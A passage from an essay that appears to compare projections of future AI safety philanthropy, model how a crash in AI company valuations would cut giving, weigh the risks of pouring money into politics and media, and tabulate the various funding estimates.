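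The Counterfactual favors mass media and politics, which can already handle large budgets. A blockbuster film costs $200 million to $300 million to make and market, and Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. *The AI Doc*, the post's own example, had an Oscar-winning director and good reviews but earned $713,480 in American cinemas, or about 64,000 tickets. The Counterfactual blames poor distribution and recommends making films for streaming services. That may be right, but the example also shows that money spent on a film can easily fail to reach many people.

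More political money could do harm. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington can use the new donations, and that they share a narrow view of tactics. Giving them as much as they can take could provoke a backlash and make politicians avoid the subject. Leicht would rather donors build a wider range of organizations first. His worry applies to The Counterfactual's plan, which would quickly put billions into campaigns.

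Chuzeville's projection of a slow start looks too pessimistic for grantmaking, since Coefficient showed in 2026 that it could approve several hundred million dollars in a month after simplifying its process. It is unclear whether the projection is also too pessimistic for spending, because many of those grants last two or three years and nobody yet knows how well the recipients will use them. A $20 billion backlog is less worrying if the money stays invested and the field can spend it later. In Chuzeville's model, capacity exceeds yearly funding after 2033, so the field could spend perhaps half the backlog by the end of 2035. That would help little if the decisive years for AI safety come before then.

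### What a crash would do

Most of the projected money depends on the value of AI companies. Chuzeville acknowledges that his result relies on two events that are likely to go well or badly together. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' share prices. Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, relies largely on Coefficient for funding, and Coefficient hopes to attract donors whose wealth is in Anthropic.

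If AI companies lost 80% of their value, as in Chen's question about a crash, and every AI-linked source in the recalculated table gave 80% less, giving from those sources would fall from $3.1 billion a year to about $0.6 billion, and the total would fall from $4.5 billion to $2.0 billion. This assumes existing funders lose nothing, although Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to AI. If existing funders had to halve their giving, the total would be about $1.3 billion, less than those funders planned to give in 2026.

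If the probability of a crash is 10%, the figure one of Chen's commenters got from Claude, the expected loss is about $250 million a year, or 6% of the total. A risk of that size hardly changes a central estimate, but it matters much more to an organization deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease.

Diversifying into other shares may not protect donors much. One commenter said the Anthropic employees they had spoken to thought an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, though the commenter wasn't sure they were right. Technology shares do tend to fall together. *Wall St. Bloodbath; VC round parties; UK Budget hangovers* (Butcher, 2026) describes a week in October when big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in value, around $500 billion of it from Alphabet, as investors questioned the cost of building AI. Private companies were still raising money at much higher valuations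 that week, which is a reason to be wary of projections based on OpenAI's last private price.

Another commenter wondered whether a crash would matter much, since safety funding might be worth far less if AI had stalled. If prices fell because the technology had stopped improving, severe risks would probably be further off and the field would have more time. But shares can also fall because of high interest rates, competition or politics. Chen gives the example of a government that shuts down Anthropic in favor of a rival's chatbot. In those cases, AI could keep improving just as fast while the people most inclined to pay for safety lost most of their money.

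Donors can reduce the risk by selling shares early and keeping the proceeds in cash or bonds until the field can use them. They would give up some growth if AI companies' share prices kept rising, but a large backlog of money in charitable accounts could then support organizations through several bad years.

### The projections compared

Most of the wealth-based estimates don't include a figure for 2030, so the table shows the yearly amount projected for the near future. The three trend-based rows and the recalculation use the assumptions described above.

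| Projection | Date | Scope | 2030 value ($ billions) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from McAleese's total | Data to 2024 | AI safety grants | 0.19 | $13 million more each year |
| Compound growth from McAleese's total | Data to 2024 | AI safety grants | 1.3 | 51% a year |
| Compound growth from 2026 plans | Data to November 2026 | AI safety commitments, broad | 7.8 | 51% a year from $1.5 billion |
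| Ransohoff | May 2026 | All causes, new AI donors | 37 to 100 | 10% to 15% payout |
| Chuzeville, available funding | July 2026 | Strict AI safety, two sources | 6.84 | Both pools become liquid in 2028 |
| Chuzeville, usable funding | July 2026 | Strict AI safety | 2 to 3, interpolated | Capacity grows by about half each year |
| Berger, interviewed by Smith | September 2026 | All causes, new AI donors | about 40 | Ransohoff's model at 10% |
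| CGD | 2026 | All causes | 50 to 100 | AI fortunes lead to large-scale giving |
| Chuzeville's model, recalculated | November 2026 prices | AI safety, mostly broad | 2.8 to 7.0 | Founders give 0.25% to 1.7% a year; OpenAI Foundation pays out up to 5% |
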